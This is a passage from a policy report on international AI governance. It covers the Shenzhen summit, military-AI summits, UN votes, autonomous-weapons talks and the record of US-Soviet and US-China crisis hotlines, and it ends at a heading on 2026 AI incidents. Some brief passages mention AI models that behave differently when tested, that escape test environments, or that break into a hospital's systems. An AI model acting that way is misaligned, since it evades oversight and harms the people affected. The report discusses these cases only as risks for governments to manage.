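The official declaration does not mention AI, although Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, reported that the leaders had also pledged closer cooperation on it. Putin said at the meeting that Russia was ready to strengthen international cooperation on governing AI, according to a Chinese state media account in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026). The leaders stated their positions on AI mostly at the APEC summit and in the separate Trump-Xi meeting, according to Key4biz's *Trump: "Ci opponiamo a qualsiasi regolamentazione dell'AI"*.

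In the proposal that matters most for crisis communication, Xi asked the three countries to "establish mechanisms for crisis communication and crisis prevention" to reduce errors and keep friction from escalating, as TASS's *China, Russia, and the US should maintain regular high-level exchanges* reports. He also wanted them to discuss sensitive issues in advance, according to Global Times' *China, Russia, US hold groundbreaking summit in South China's Shenzhen* (2026). The reported passages don't name AI, but such mechanisms could carry a warning about a runaway AI agent as easily as one about a missile test.

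The mechanism isn't in the declaration either. Officials usually settle such texts before leaders meet, so Xi may have raised it too late, or one of the others may have objected. For now it is only Xi's suggestion, so it has less support than the US-China incident channel, which both governments have agreed to create.

The promised nuclear dialogue offers a better opening. In the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral* (2026), the China specialist Bonnie Glaser notes that the declaration sets no timetable and names no delegations. She thinks arms reductions are unlikely but a dialogue on risk is achievable, and suggests it could cover crisis communication and the dangers of new technologies. AI in nuclear command would fit under both topics. The simplest first step would be for Russia to endorse the Lima statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, because this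 wouldn't require drafting a new principle.

Beijing may worry that any three-way nuclear talks will lead to limits on its arsenal. Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China has an estimated 600 or more warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and that Beijing wants the other two to make substantial cuts first. But a promise about who decides to launch a missile doesn't limit how many missiles a country has, so China could make one without weakening its case that they should cut first.

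A meeting this small also leaves little evidence of what was said. Putin said afterwards that the leaders had moved from prepared remarks to an open exchange of views, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk (2026). Candour is the main reason to meet in a small group, but the public then depends on what each participant chooses to disclose. That can be a problem. Beijing, for example, has not confirmed Bessent's account of the Trump-Xi understanding on military AI.

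### The five recognised nuclear powers

An older forum also includes Britain and France. Officials from the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have met as a group since 2009, when Britain hosted the first conference. They compare doctrines and definitions, and in 2015 they published a China-led glossary of nuclear terms. Agreeing on definitions is slow, but a group that could agree on an official definition of "deterrence" might do the same for "human control".

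On 3 January 2022 the leaders of all five nuclear-weapon states declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. President Ronald Reagan had used the phrase in 1984, and the United States and the Soviet Union adopted it the next year, as Ozimek recalls. Seven weeks after the five leaders repeated it, Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and within days Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert. The Shenzhen declaration restored the statement even though it had failed to calm the crisis over Ukraine.

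The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty are already partway to a rule on AI, because only China and Russia have yet to accept the "informing and executing" wording on human control. But the treaty's review process, the natural forum for such a rule, is struggling. Jiji Press (2026) reports in *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* that the 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus.

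The four other nuclear-armed states would also be missing. One of them, India, has already moved towards the Lima principle on its own. On 19 October 2026 its representative told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports. The statement adds to India's 2003 doctrine and suggests that a government outside the small group may accept a principle it did not help to write.

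### Summits on military AI

Governments have held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, usually called REAIM. The Netherlands hosted the first with South Korea, South Korea hosted the second, and Spain hosted the third.

| Summit | Outcome document | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
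| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 4-5 February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No |

Russia endorsed none of these documents. The A Coruña document was the first that neither the United States nor China supported, according to RSIS, a research school in Singapore (2026).

Of the 85 countries at the A Coruña meeting, 35 signed the declaration's 20 principles on the day. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* lists several, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and training. Governments would also share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", which allows any of them to share nothing. The later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45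 countries. Three of them, Britain, France and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons.

The fall in support may reflect changed politics as well as a more demanding text. The United States had a new government, and delegates said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). RSIS doubts whether a fourth summit will take place, and thinks any successor would have to do more than produce another document.

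These meetings bring in people whom diplomats seldom meet. Representatives of industry, academia and civil society attended the one in A Coruña, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, which has advised the host governments. A company that writes targeting software can learn at such a meeting what a testing rule would require, but it is unlikely to describe its own product's failures in front of competitors and foreign officials.

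The United States also wrote its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, and launched it at the summit in The Hague. In the first version, it asked states to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The version that other countries began to endorse that November omitted this clause, perhaps because most of them had no nuclear weapons and no reason to take a position on them. Dozens of countries endorsed the declaration, though not China or Russia, but the omitted clause would have mattered most to the few with nuclear weapons.

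### From Bletchley to New Delhi

A separate series of summits deals with AI in general. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier models. China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the main statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

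The agenda widened with successive summits. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France chose "action" and India, which hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, chose "impact". A broader agenda gives poorer countries more reason to come, since many of them care more about access to AI than about frontier models escaping control. It also leaves less time for the questions that Washington and Beijing are now discussing. Still, Bletchley showed that the two governments can sign the same text about dangerous AI with 26 other countries present, as long as it commits them to little.

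### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly can adopt a text on military AI without the consent of the great powers. In November 2024 its disarmament committee approved such a resolution by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Only North Korea and Russia voted against it. The United States joined them in voting against a follow-up in the full Assembly in 2025.

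The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the Assembly's 2025 votes:

| Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Great powers that did not vote in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | US and Russia against |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | US and Russia against, China abstaining |
| AI in nuclear command, control and communications | 118 | 9 | 44 | US, Russia, Britain and France against |

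The third vote was on a resolution demanding "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems. Three of the governments that rejected it had promised something similar in 2022, and their votes are poor evidence that they want machines to run their arsenals. The resolution covers the whole command, control and communications system, whereas the 2022 promise covers critical actions. The resolution also treats human control as a stopgap until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons, and it comes from an Assembly in which almost no members have them. Nuclear powers dislike taking such demands from others, even demands they already meet.

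The votes also show how little a large majority can achieve. General Assembly resolutions of this kind create no legal duties, so a government that loses by 167 votes to 5 does not have to change anything. The main decision in the military AI text was to hold informal exchanges in Geneva.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

A treaty forum gives states a veto, so its texts take longer to agree on but are harder to dismiss. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers, decide by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons for years. In early September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards possible treaty talks, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

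The parties met for a week in November and finished on the 21st, two days after the Shenzhen summit, after negotiating past four in the morning. They agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections had forced the parties to cancel several formal meetings earlier that week.

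Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to hold further talks on regulating AI weapons a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half empty. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said the agreement meant "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

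Fihn has a point about the delay, because armies will buy many drones before 2028. But the September definition may be more valuable than it looks, because any party could have blocked it, and the United States, China and Russia did not. Washington and Beijing have found definitions difficult, and they could use this one in their own talks.

### Who should write rules for the world

Trump stated his position most plainly at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, where he said the United States opposed any global regulation that could restrain superintelligence and would not let it happen. He called superintelligence the greatest technological change since the Industrial Revolution. He also acknowledged that AI has some bad elements that need careful handling, according to Interfax-Ukraine. He seems willing to discuss those with Xi, as long as the talks do not become an institution.

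China, which prefers the UN, called at the Security Council in September for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety. The Russian news site CNews (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position served some major powers' attempt to keep their technological lead through monopoly. A joint statement by China and Russia, which Xi and Putin signed in Moscow in May 2025, also backed an important UN role and warned against using AI as a tool of hegemony, according to Haber Aktüel's *Çin Ve Rusya, Yapay Zeka İşbirliğini Destekliyor*.

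Beijing's support for the UN as a forum may be sincere, but it also serves China's interests. Most UN members are developing countries that want access to AI, and China can offer it while complaining about American chip controls. Backing the UN as a forum also doesn't oblige China to support what the UN produces, and China abstained in a 2025 vote on autonomous weapons.

Russia tried to use the same appeal in November 2026. With Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, it sponsored a resolution calling for wider access to AI and warning against its monopolisation by a few companies and states. The text expressly excludes military uses, and Russia had opposed all three texts on military AI a year earlier. A UN committee approved the resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee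 approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Seventy-nine is well under half the UN's membership, so the vote was hardly a mandate to govern AI. The full Assembly takes up the resolution in December.

### What unofficial talks add

Experts can discuss faults that no delegation would admit to. At a Brookings event on 6 October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argued for technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control, what to do about models that behave differently when they detect a test, and how to build sealed test environments that models cannot escape. He thought such exchanges could improve safety without binding limits. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, preferred standards and guidelines. He rejected an arms control framework for now because the US and China see the risks differently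 and lack the data. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports both views.

At the same event, Kyle Chan stressed that official talks matter because they show Chinese participants that the leadership approves. That suggests unofficial dialogue with China is limited on its own, since even a professor in Beijing who represents no one may need to know that the government wants the conversation. Official and unofficial talks work better together, with officials giving permission and experts doing some of the slow drafting.

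An idea from unofficial talks can end up in a treaty. Early in 1964, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. The Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Many Soviet officials found the argument perverse, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it in 1967 when he heard it in person from the US defence secretary. Yet in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, whose preamble says that limiting defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms.

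The scientists deserve only part of the credit. American officials had made the same case, and both governments knew that missile defences were expensive and might not work. But Soviet scientists had heard the argument from colleagues years before their government had to answer it in a negotiation. The treaty came eight years after Udaipur, whereas Tianjiao Jiang's proposed red lines for AI in nuclear command were less than three months old when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

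### Who is missing from the small table

Small forums have a better record on anything the great powers must do themselves. The Lima sentence, the plan for an incident channel and the promise of a nuclear dialogue all came from meetings of two or three governments. Big forums have produced longer texts, but the United States has lately declined to support them. Small groups also suit the subject because officials will not explain their missile warning systems to 190 delegations.

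The objection to talks among only two or three powers is that other countries live with the results. The Asian Age's *Trump, Xi, Putin Agree on ‘Peace Declaration’* reports that smaller states worried the three leaders in Shenzhen might shape decisions about these states' security and economies without them. In Impacto Castex's *Xi, Trump y Putin celebraron una cumbre sobre desarme nuclear*, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, complained that the European Union had been left out. He considers the EU, not Russia, one of the three main world powers. He also said the three leaders disagreed on practically everything and so could agree on nothing.

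The three presidents did agree on something, and the third point of their declaration strengthens the objection. It tells the International Criminal Court to respect the immunity of officials like themselves. The court wants Putin arrested, and Washington has sanctioned it. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," Jonathan Eyal of RUSI, a London think tank, said of that clause in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026). A small group can agree quickly because the people who would object are not taking part.

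Countries outside the talks may be the first that AI harms. For example, an American AI agent might break into a hospital's computers in Kenya, which has no seat in the US-China dialogue. If Chinese engineers noticed the agent first, they might warn Washington but not Nairobi. Excluding Kenya would also hamper the two powers' own investigation, because Kenya would hold the server logs they need to work out what happened.

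The size of the forum should therefore depend on who has to act. The nuclear powers can begin with a rule on launch orders and missile warning, preferably in the dialogue promised in Shenzhen, and add Britain and France early because they have already accepted the stricter wording. Rules for autonomous weapons belong in Geneva despite the veto, since dozens of countries will own such weapons. For AI incidents, Washington and Beijing could build their channel alone and still promise to alert any third country an incident has reached, though the clauses they published in September contain no such promise.

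## What earlier crisis hotlines did and where they failed

US officials announced plans for an AI incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Washington and Beijing have set up at least three hotlines since 1998, but Chinese officials have left most of the emergency calls unanswered. Washington and Moscow set up their hotlines earlier and used them far more, though not always to ease tensions.

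### Twelve hours in October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President John F. Kennedy a 3,000-word letter offering a settlement. Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode it, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a technical history of the hotline. By the time the White House had drafted a reply, a second, tougher message had arrived. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes how Kennedy's advisers based decisions on guesses about which letter showed what Moscow wanted. Both leaders ended up communicating through the news media because it was faster.

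The idea of a direct link dated from the 1950s, but American diplomats and generals reportedly did not want a president talking to the Russians without their knowledge. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States proposed a link in December 1962. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June. The first test messages went out on 30 August.

The memorandum required very little of the two governments and did not oblige them to reply to messages. Each had to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*.

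The Washington-Moscow hotline has always carried written messages rather than phone calls. It began with teleprinters, moved to fax machines in the 1980s and has used email since 2008. Written messages give leaders time to think, whereas on a call they would have to give some answer immediately. Each side writes in its own language and the receiving side translates, so neither relies on the other's translator to convey nuance. The original cipher machines were a Norwegian model that anyone could buy, so neither government had to reveal its own codes to the other.

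Operators test the Washington-Moscow hotline every hour, with Washington sending on the even hours and Moscow on the odd ones. The test messages are usually poems, stories or passages about nature. On the American side, six teams of two have covered the day in eight-hour shifts, each led by an officer who can translate a message on sight and judge whether to wake the president. The early cable still failed several times, including once when a Danish bulldozer driver cut it and once when a Finnish farmer ploughed it up.

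### What the Moscow link carried

The Soviet government first used the hotline to Washington on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, then discovered that the line ended at the Pentagon and had to order a quick connection to the White House. Almost four years of hourly tests had shown that the machines worked, but nobody had tested the last step from the Pentagon to the president.

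The two governments exchanged 20 messages during that six-day war. In most of them, they explained what their fleets were doing in the eastern Mediterranean, where the ships had come dangerously close to each other. Three concerned the USS Liberty, an American spy ship that Israeli forces had attacked. The hotline's founders had intended it for such messages. But on 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped within hours, and President Lyndon Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet towards Syria. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at this critical moment.

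Later leaders also used the hotline to apply pressure. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger helped draft a hotline message to Moscow to "keep up the pressure", as he put it in his memoirs. Jimmy Carter claimed to have sent his toughest message as president over the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The technical history also lists messages about the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Cyprus in 1974, Poland in 1981 and Lebanon in 1982.

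According to the same history, the link was apparently not used during two misunderstandings of the kind it was built for. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a full Soviet missile attack that did not exist, and in November 1983, a NATO exercise alarmed Moscow. Any list of the link's uses is probably incomplete, however, because only the president may reveal that it has been used.

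The two sides also disagreed about using the hotline for non-emergency messages. In its 1962 proposal, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Washington wanted to reserve the link for emergencies but thought other messages would do it no harm. When Carter later used it to send Leonid Brezhnev a personal note, the Soviets considered this improper.

### Rules for accidents and for ships

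Governments that set up a hotline still have to decide when to use it. On 30 September 1971, Washington and Moscow agreed on some of those occasions. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems. Each would also give notice of missile tests that flew beyond its territory towards the other. A further protocol on urgent messages followed in 1976 and may have stayed secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

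A government had to report a warning only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and the government that had the alarm judged that for itself. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon told Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. The alarm was false, and Odom later wondered how he would have used the remaining four or five minutes. After a much larger false alarm on 9 November, Brezhnev complained about it in a letter to Carter, so Moscow evidently did not think Washington had kept it properly informed.

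The agreement on incidents at sea had a better record. In the 1960s American and Soviet crews bumped each other's ships, flew low over them and practised attacking them. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes over an American aircraft carrier, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's entire crew. Washington proposed talks that year, and the two navies signed the agreement on 25 May 1972.

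The rules required ships to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and stay out of the way of carriers launching aircraft. They barred crews from simulating attacks or shining searchlights at another ship's bridge. The Soviets had also wanted fixed minimum distances, but the US Navy opposed them. The Soviets gave way on the understanding that the matter could come up again. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it was still unresolved 45 years later.

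Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo took the figures from an article by a retired admiral and doesn't explain how incidents were counted. Relations were also improving in 1972, which might have made captains more careful anyway. Better evidence comes from October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in a war, and no serious incident occurred between them.

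The agreement let naval officers protest through the naval attaché at the other side's embassy and raise the matter again at a yearly review. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet crews of eight violations around a single ship, the USS Harlan County, in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, objected that postponement would let the Soviets claim that Washington had breached the agreement, and that the review was the place to seek redress. The delegation went, as Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. The Americans skipped the parties outside the capital, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

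In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that certain kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at a review. He was defending his own programme, but he also admitted that the US Navy had had to change how its pilots approached Soviet bombers. The reviews continued, with gaps of several years, until at least July 2017. They did not prevent all harassment, since Russian jets made low passes over American destroyers in 2016 and 2017.

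### The risk reduction centres and the cyber messages of 2016

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, one at the State Department and the other at the Soviet defence ministry. The centres began work the following April. Their staff work around the clock, mainly handling notices of missile launches and weapons movements. By early 2023 the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty alone. Russia stopped sending those when it suspended the treaty that year, but said it would still announce its missile launches under an older agreement.

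Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the system to cybersecurity in June 2013. The White House (2013) listed three measures: a channel between the two countries' computer emergency teams, permission to send urgent cyber messages between the risk reduction centres, and a direct link between senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin. According to Arms Control Law's *Call Me, Maybe* (2013), the emergency teams were meant to exchange technical information about malicious software, the centres were meant to handle formal questions about serious incidents, and the direct link was for managing a crisis.

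The Obama administration first used what it called the cyber hotline in 2016, over Russian interference in the presidential election. Press accounts date the first message to 31 October, eight days before the vote. Obama had already confronted Putin in person in September. His national security adviser, Susan Rice, saw the new message as an answer to Russian complaints that Washington was not using official channels, rather than as an escalation.

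The Senate Intelligence Committee counted eight messages, four from each side, but only three had any substance. The first referred to the scanning of state election systems, and the Americans later added technical details. Russia denied any connection and said it had suffered some of the same activity.

The line carried the messages, and someone replied. But Washington was accusing Russia of a deliberate operation, and a line for clearing up misunderstandings is of limited use when the sender believes there was none. The case is still the nearest precedent for an AI agent breaking into a foreign hospital, because the victim's government sent technical evidence and got a denial it did not believe.

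### The lines to Beijing

Washington and Beijing created their first two mechanisms in 1998. In January they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers from both sides meet to discuss safety at sea. It did not include a code of conduct like the American-Soviet one. In April they announced a secure telephone link between the presidents, which President Bill Clinton said would make it easier to confer at a moment's notice.

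The defence telephone link came ten years later, after long American lobbying. To use it, one capital asks the other for a call between senior officials on encrypted lines, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). Officials can talk sooner. In 2014, the two sides named the link in a non-binding memorandum as one way to notify each other of major military activities. A second non-binding memorandum dealt with behaviour in encounters between their forces. They added video to the link in 2015.

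The United States and China made a separate arrangement for cyberattacks. When Xi visited Washington in September 2015, he and Obama promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer for the benefit of its companies. They also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline for cases where one side thought the other was handling a request for help badly. The hotline opened in 2016. No crisis call over it is publicly known, and the dialogue lapsed during Trump's first term. The security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the promise, so the arrangement cannot explain all of it.

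### The calls that failed

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its crew for eleven days. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador, but Pacific Forum (2022) reports 24 hours and adds that the presidential line went unused. An expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* said that President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach his counterpart, Jiang Zemin, and failed. The ambassador eventually negotiated the crew's release. Officers discussed the collision at a special meeting under the maritime agreement in September, long after the danger had passed.

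The presidential line had already failed once, in 1999, when Jiang refused to take Clinton's call for several days after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

The defence link did little better at first. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. The Americans called over the link, but "No one answered. It just rang," recalled Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy. The two militaries did not talk until about 24 hours later. In 2016, a Chinese crew seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged radio messages asking for its return and then ignored them. Neither side seems to have tried to use the link.

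In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims. Neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Milley, could reach his Chinese counterpart. China then cancelled planned talks between commanders, defence policy talks and the maritime consultations. Around the same time, its armed forces held exercises around Taiwan that SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) calls unprecedented. The US and Chinese militaries therefore stopped talking while they were putting more ships and aircraft near each other.

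Biden and Xi said in November 2022 that some of the dialogues would resume. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The United States said the balloon was for spying, but China said it was for weather research. Within hours, Austin asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, who declined. Wei's ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

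RSIS's *A Crisis in Communication* argues that a quick call could have settled the matter. That seems optimistic, because by then the balloon was in the sea and both governments had publicly committed to incompatible stories. A Chinese call several days earlier, when the balloon first drifted towards American airspace, would probably have helped more, but there is no public record of one.

The defence link did work at least once. In the autumn of 2020, Chinese officers feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the American election. The Pentagon learned of their fear through unofficial talks, and Milley then used the link to tell his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming.

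### Why nobody picks up

Part of the problem is that the Chinese staff who answer the line have little authority. David Sedney, who negotiated the defence link for the Pentagon, said that they answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings, but on anything sensitive they would promise to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened. Freeman and McFarland explain that China's system gives little power to anyone below the top, and that a junior officer who talked to a foreign government on his own might be accused of being under foreign influence. He is safer saying nothing until the leadership has agreed on a position, which can take days.

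This explains the delays of 2001 and 2009 fairly well. It fits 2023 less well, because Beijing decided to refuse the call that year and published a reason within days.

A second explanation is that Beijing regards hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", the phrase in Freeman and McFarland's title. If American crews know that a phone call can keep a collision from escalating, they may fly closer to China's coast. Beijing would rather they stayed away, and not knowing what would follow an accident gives them one reason to.

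Chinese leaders may also treat contact as a favour that they withdraw when the other side misbehaves. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, told senators in 2023 that China opened and closed channels to show its pleasure or displeasure. Rank matters too. In 2021, Chinese media complained that Austin had broken protocol by not asking to meet Wei, his direct counterpart, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). Freeman and McFarland add a more calculating motive, noting that Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and that an early call could waste those chances.

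China's case is stronger than frustrated American officials tend to admit. In 2001 the United States was flying spy planes near Hainan, while China flew no such missions near the American coast. Agreeing to rules for passing safely would imply that the planes have a right to be there, which Beijing disputes. The United States and the Soviet Union had no such dispute, because their large navies followed each other around the world and both countries wanted free access to the oceans.

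Some Americans have opposed a US-China agreement on incidents at sea because, like Beijing, they distrusted safety rules that might concede something else. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, thought the two countries' views of the law of the sea could not be reconciled. He pointed out that a deal between navies would not cover the fishing boats and civilian patrol ships behind most of the harassment of American vessels, and he worried that it would flatter the Chinese navy. The Pentagon and the State Department rejected the idea for years.

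Chinese scholars also point to the imbalance in power between China and the United States. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that Washington and Moscow were militarily matched, whereas China is weaker and cannot safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says China puts its ability to retaliate, and the secrecy that protects it, ahead of reassurance. Beijing also believes that crises arise because Washington refuses to respect China's political system and core interests, and it sees crisis lines as a distraction from that cause.

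Washington has also withdrawn contact. It called off Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing because of the balloon, and Congress restricted cooperation with the Russian military after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In 2023 Washington asked for meetings with China's next defence minister, Li Shangfu, but kept him under sanctions. Beijing refused, citing the sanctions.

The seatbelt argument fits the refusals of 2022 and 2023, when Beijing thought Washington had provoked the crisis, and the call of 2020, when the American general was offering restraint. But it is a poor excuse for ignoring radio messages after a Chinese crew had taken another country's drone. It may also have less force for AI, because an agent escaping from a test in California is unlike a military patrol off China's coast. Beijing could still suspect, though, that a polite warning was meant to excuse a careless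 American company.

### Which features went with use

| Arrangement | Purpose | Operator | Routine traffic | Authority to reply | Record in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | Messages between leaders | US military, Soviet civilians | Hourly tests | The leader | Used in 1967, 1973 and other wars, sometimes for threats; apparently silent in the false alarm of November 1979 |
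| US-Soviet incidents at sea, 1972 | Prevent collisions and harassment | The two navies | Yearly reviews, protests through attachés | Naval officers, within agreed rules | No serious incident in the 1973 war; review held in 1980 |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987, with cyber messages from 2013 | Notices, later also cyber questions | State Department, Moscow's defence ministry | Thousands of notices | Staff forward messages, senior officials decide | Eight cyber messages around the 2016 election, met with denial |
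| US-China leaders' line, 1998 | Calls between presidents | Not public | Not public | The leader | No prompt contact in 1999 or 2001 |
| US-China maritime consultations, 1998 | Discuss safety at sea | The two militaries | Periodic meetings | Delegations | Met months after the 2001 collision; cancelled by China in 2022 |
| US-China defence link, 2008 | Calls between defence chiefs | The two defence ministries | Test calls, holiday greetings | Senior leaders, with 48 hours or more to respond | A day's silence in 2009, success in 2020, refusal in 2023 |
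| US-China cyber hotline, agreed 2015 | Disputes over cybercrime cases | Law enforcement and security agencies | Requests for help with cases | Not public | No known use |

Officials recommend routine traffic more often than any other hotline feature, and the Moscow arrangements had plenty of it. But staff in Beijing also answered their test calls and then failed to answer the real ones. Test calls show that the equipment works and that somebody is awake, without giving that person permission to speak.

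Giving officials authority over a narrow subject looks more promising. American and Soviet naval officers could settle complaints about searchlights or low flying without resolving the dispute over Afghanistan. They also had written rules to refer to. The US-China maritime talks had regular meetings but no such rules at the start, and they stopped when political relations worsened.

The content of a call seems to matter as much as the hotline. Milley's message in 2020 told the Chinese something they badly wanted to hear and asked for nothing in return. Many of the 1967 messages likewise explained what the sender's own ships were doing. In 2023, Austin wanted to explain why the United States had just shot down a Chinese aircraft, and Wei might have seemed to accept the explanation simply by taking the call.

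None of this proves that any feature caused a line to work. The seven arrangements in the table cover only two pairs of countries, which differ in many other ways. The United States has always had far more nuclear weapons than China, whereas the Soviet Union had roughly caught up by the 1970s. Washington and Moscow set up their first link soon after the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both. Most of their known hotline messages concerned wars between other countries, whereas the failed calls to Beijing followed direct clashes over a pilot's death, a bombed embassy or a downed balloon. Moscow might have ignored calls after such clashes too, and Beijing might answer during a war between other countries. The record is also one-sided, because most accounts of unanswered calls come from the Americans who placed them.

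## Deciding which AI incidents to report to a rival

Before a government can warn a rival about an AI incident, its officials have to learn of the incident, work out what kind of event it was and decide whether it is serious enough to report. The United States and China have published no threshold for that decision, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In the incidents of 2026, the companies involved were slow to notice what their own models had done, which suggests that governments will struggle even to learn of incidents.

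### Three incidents from 2026

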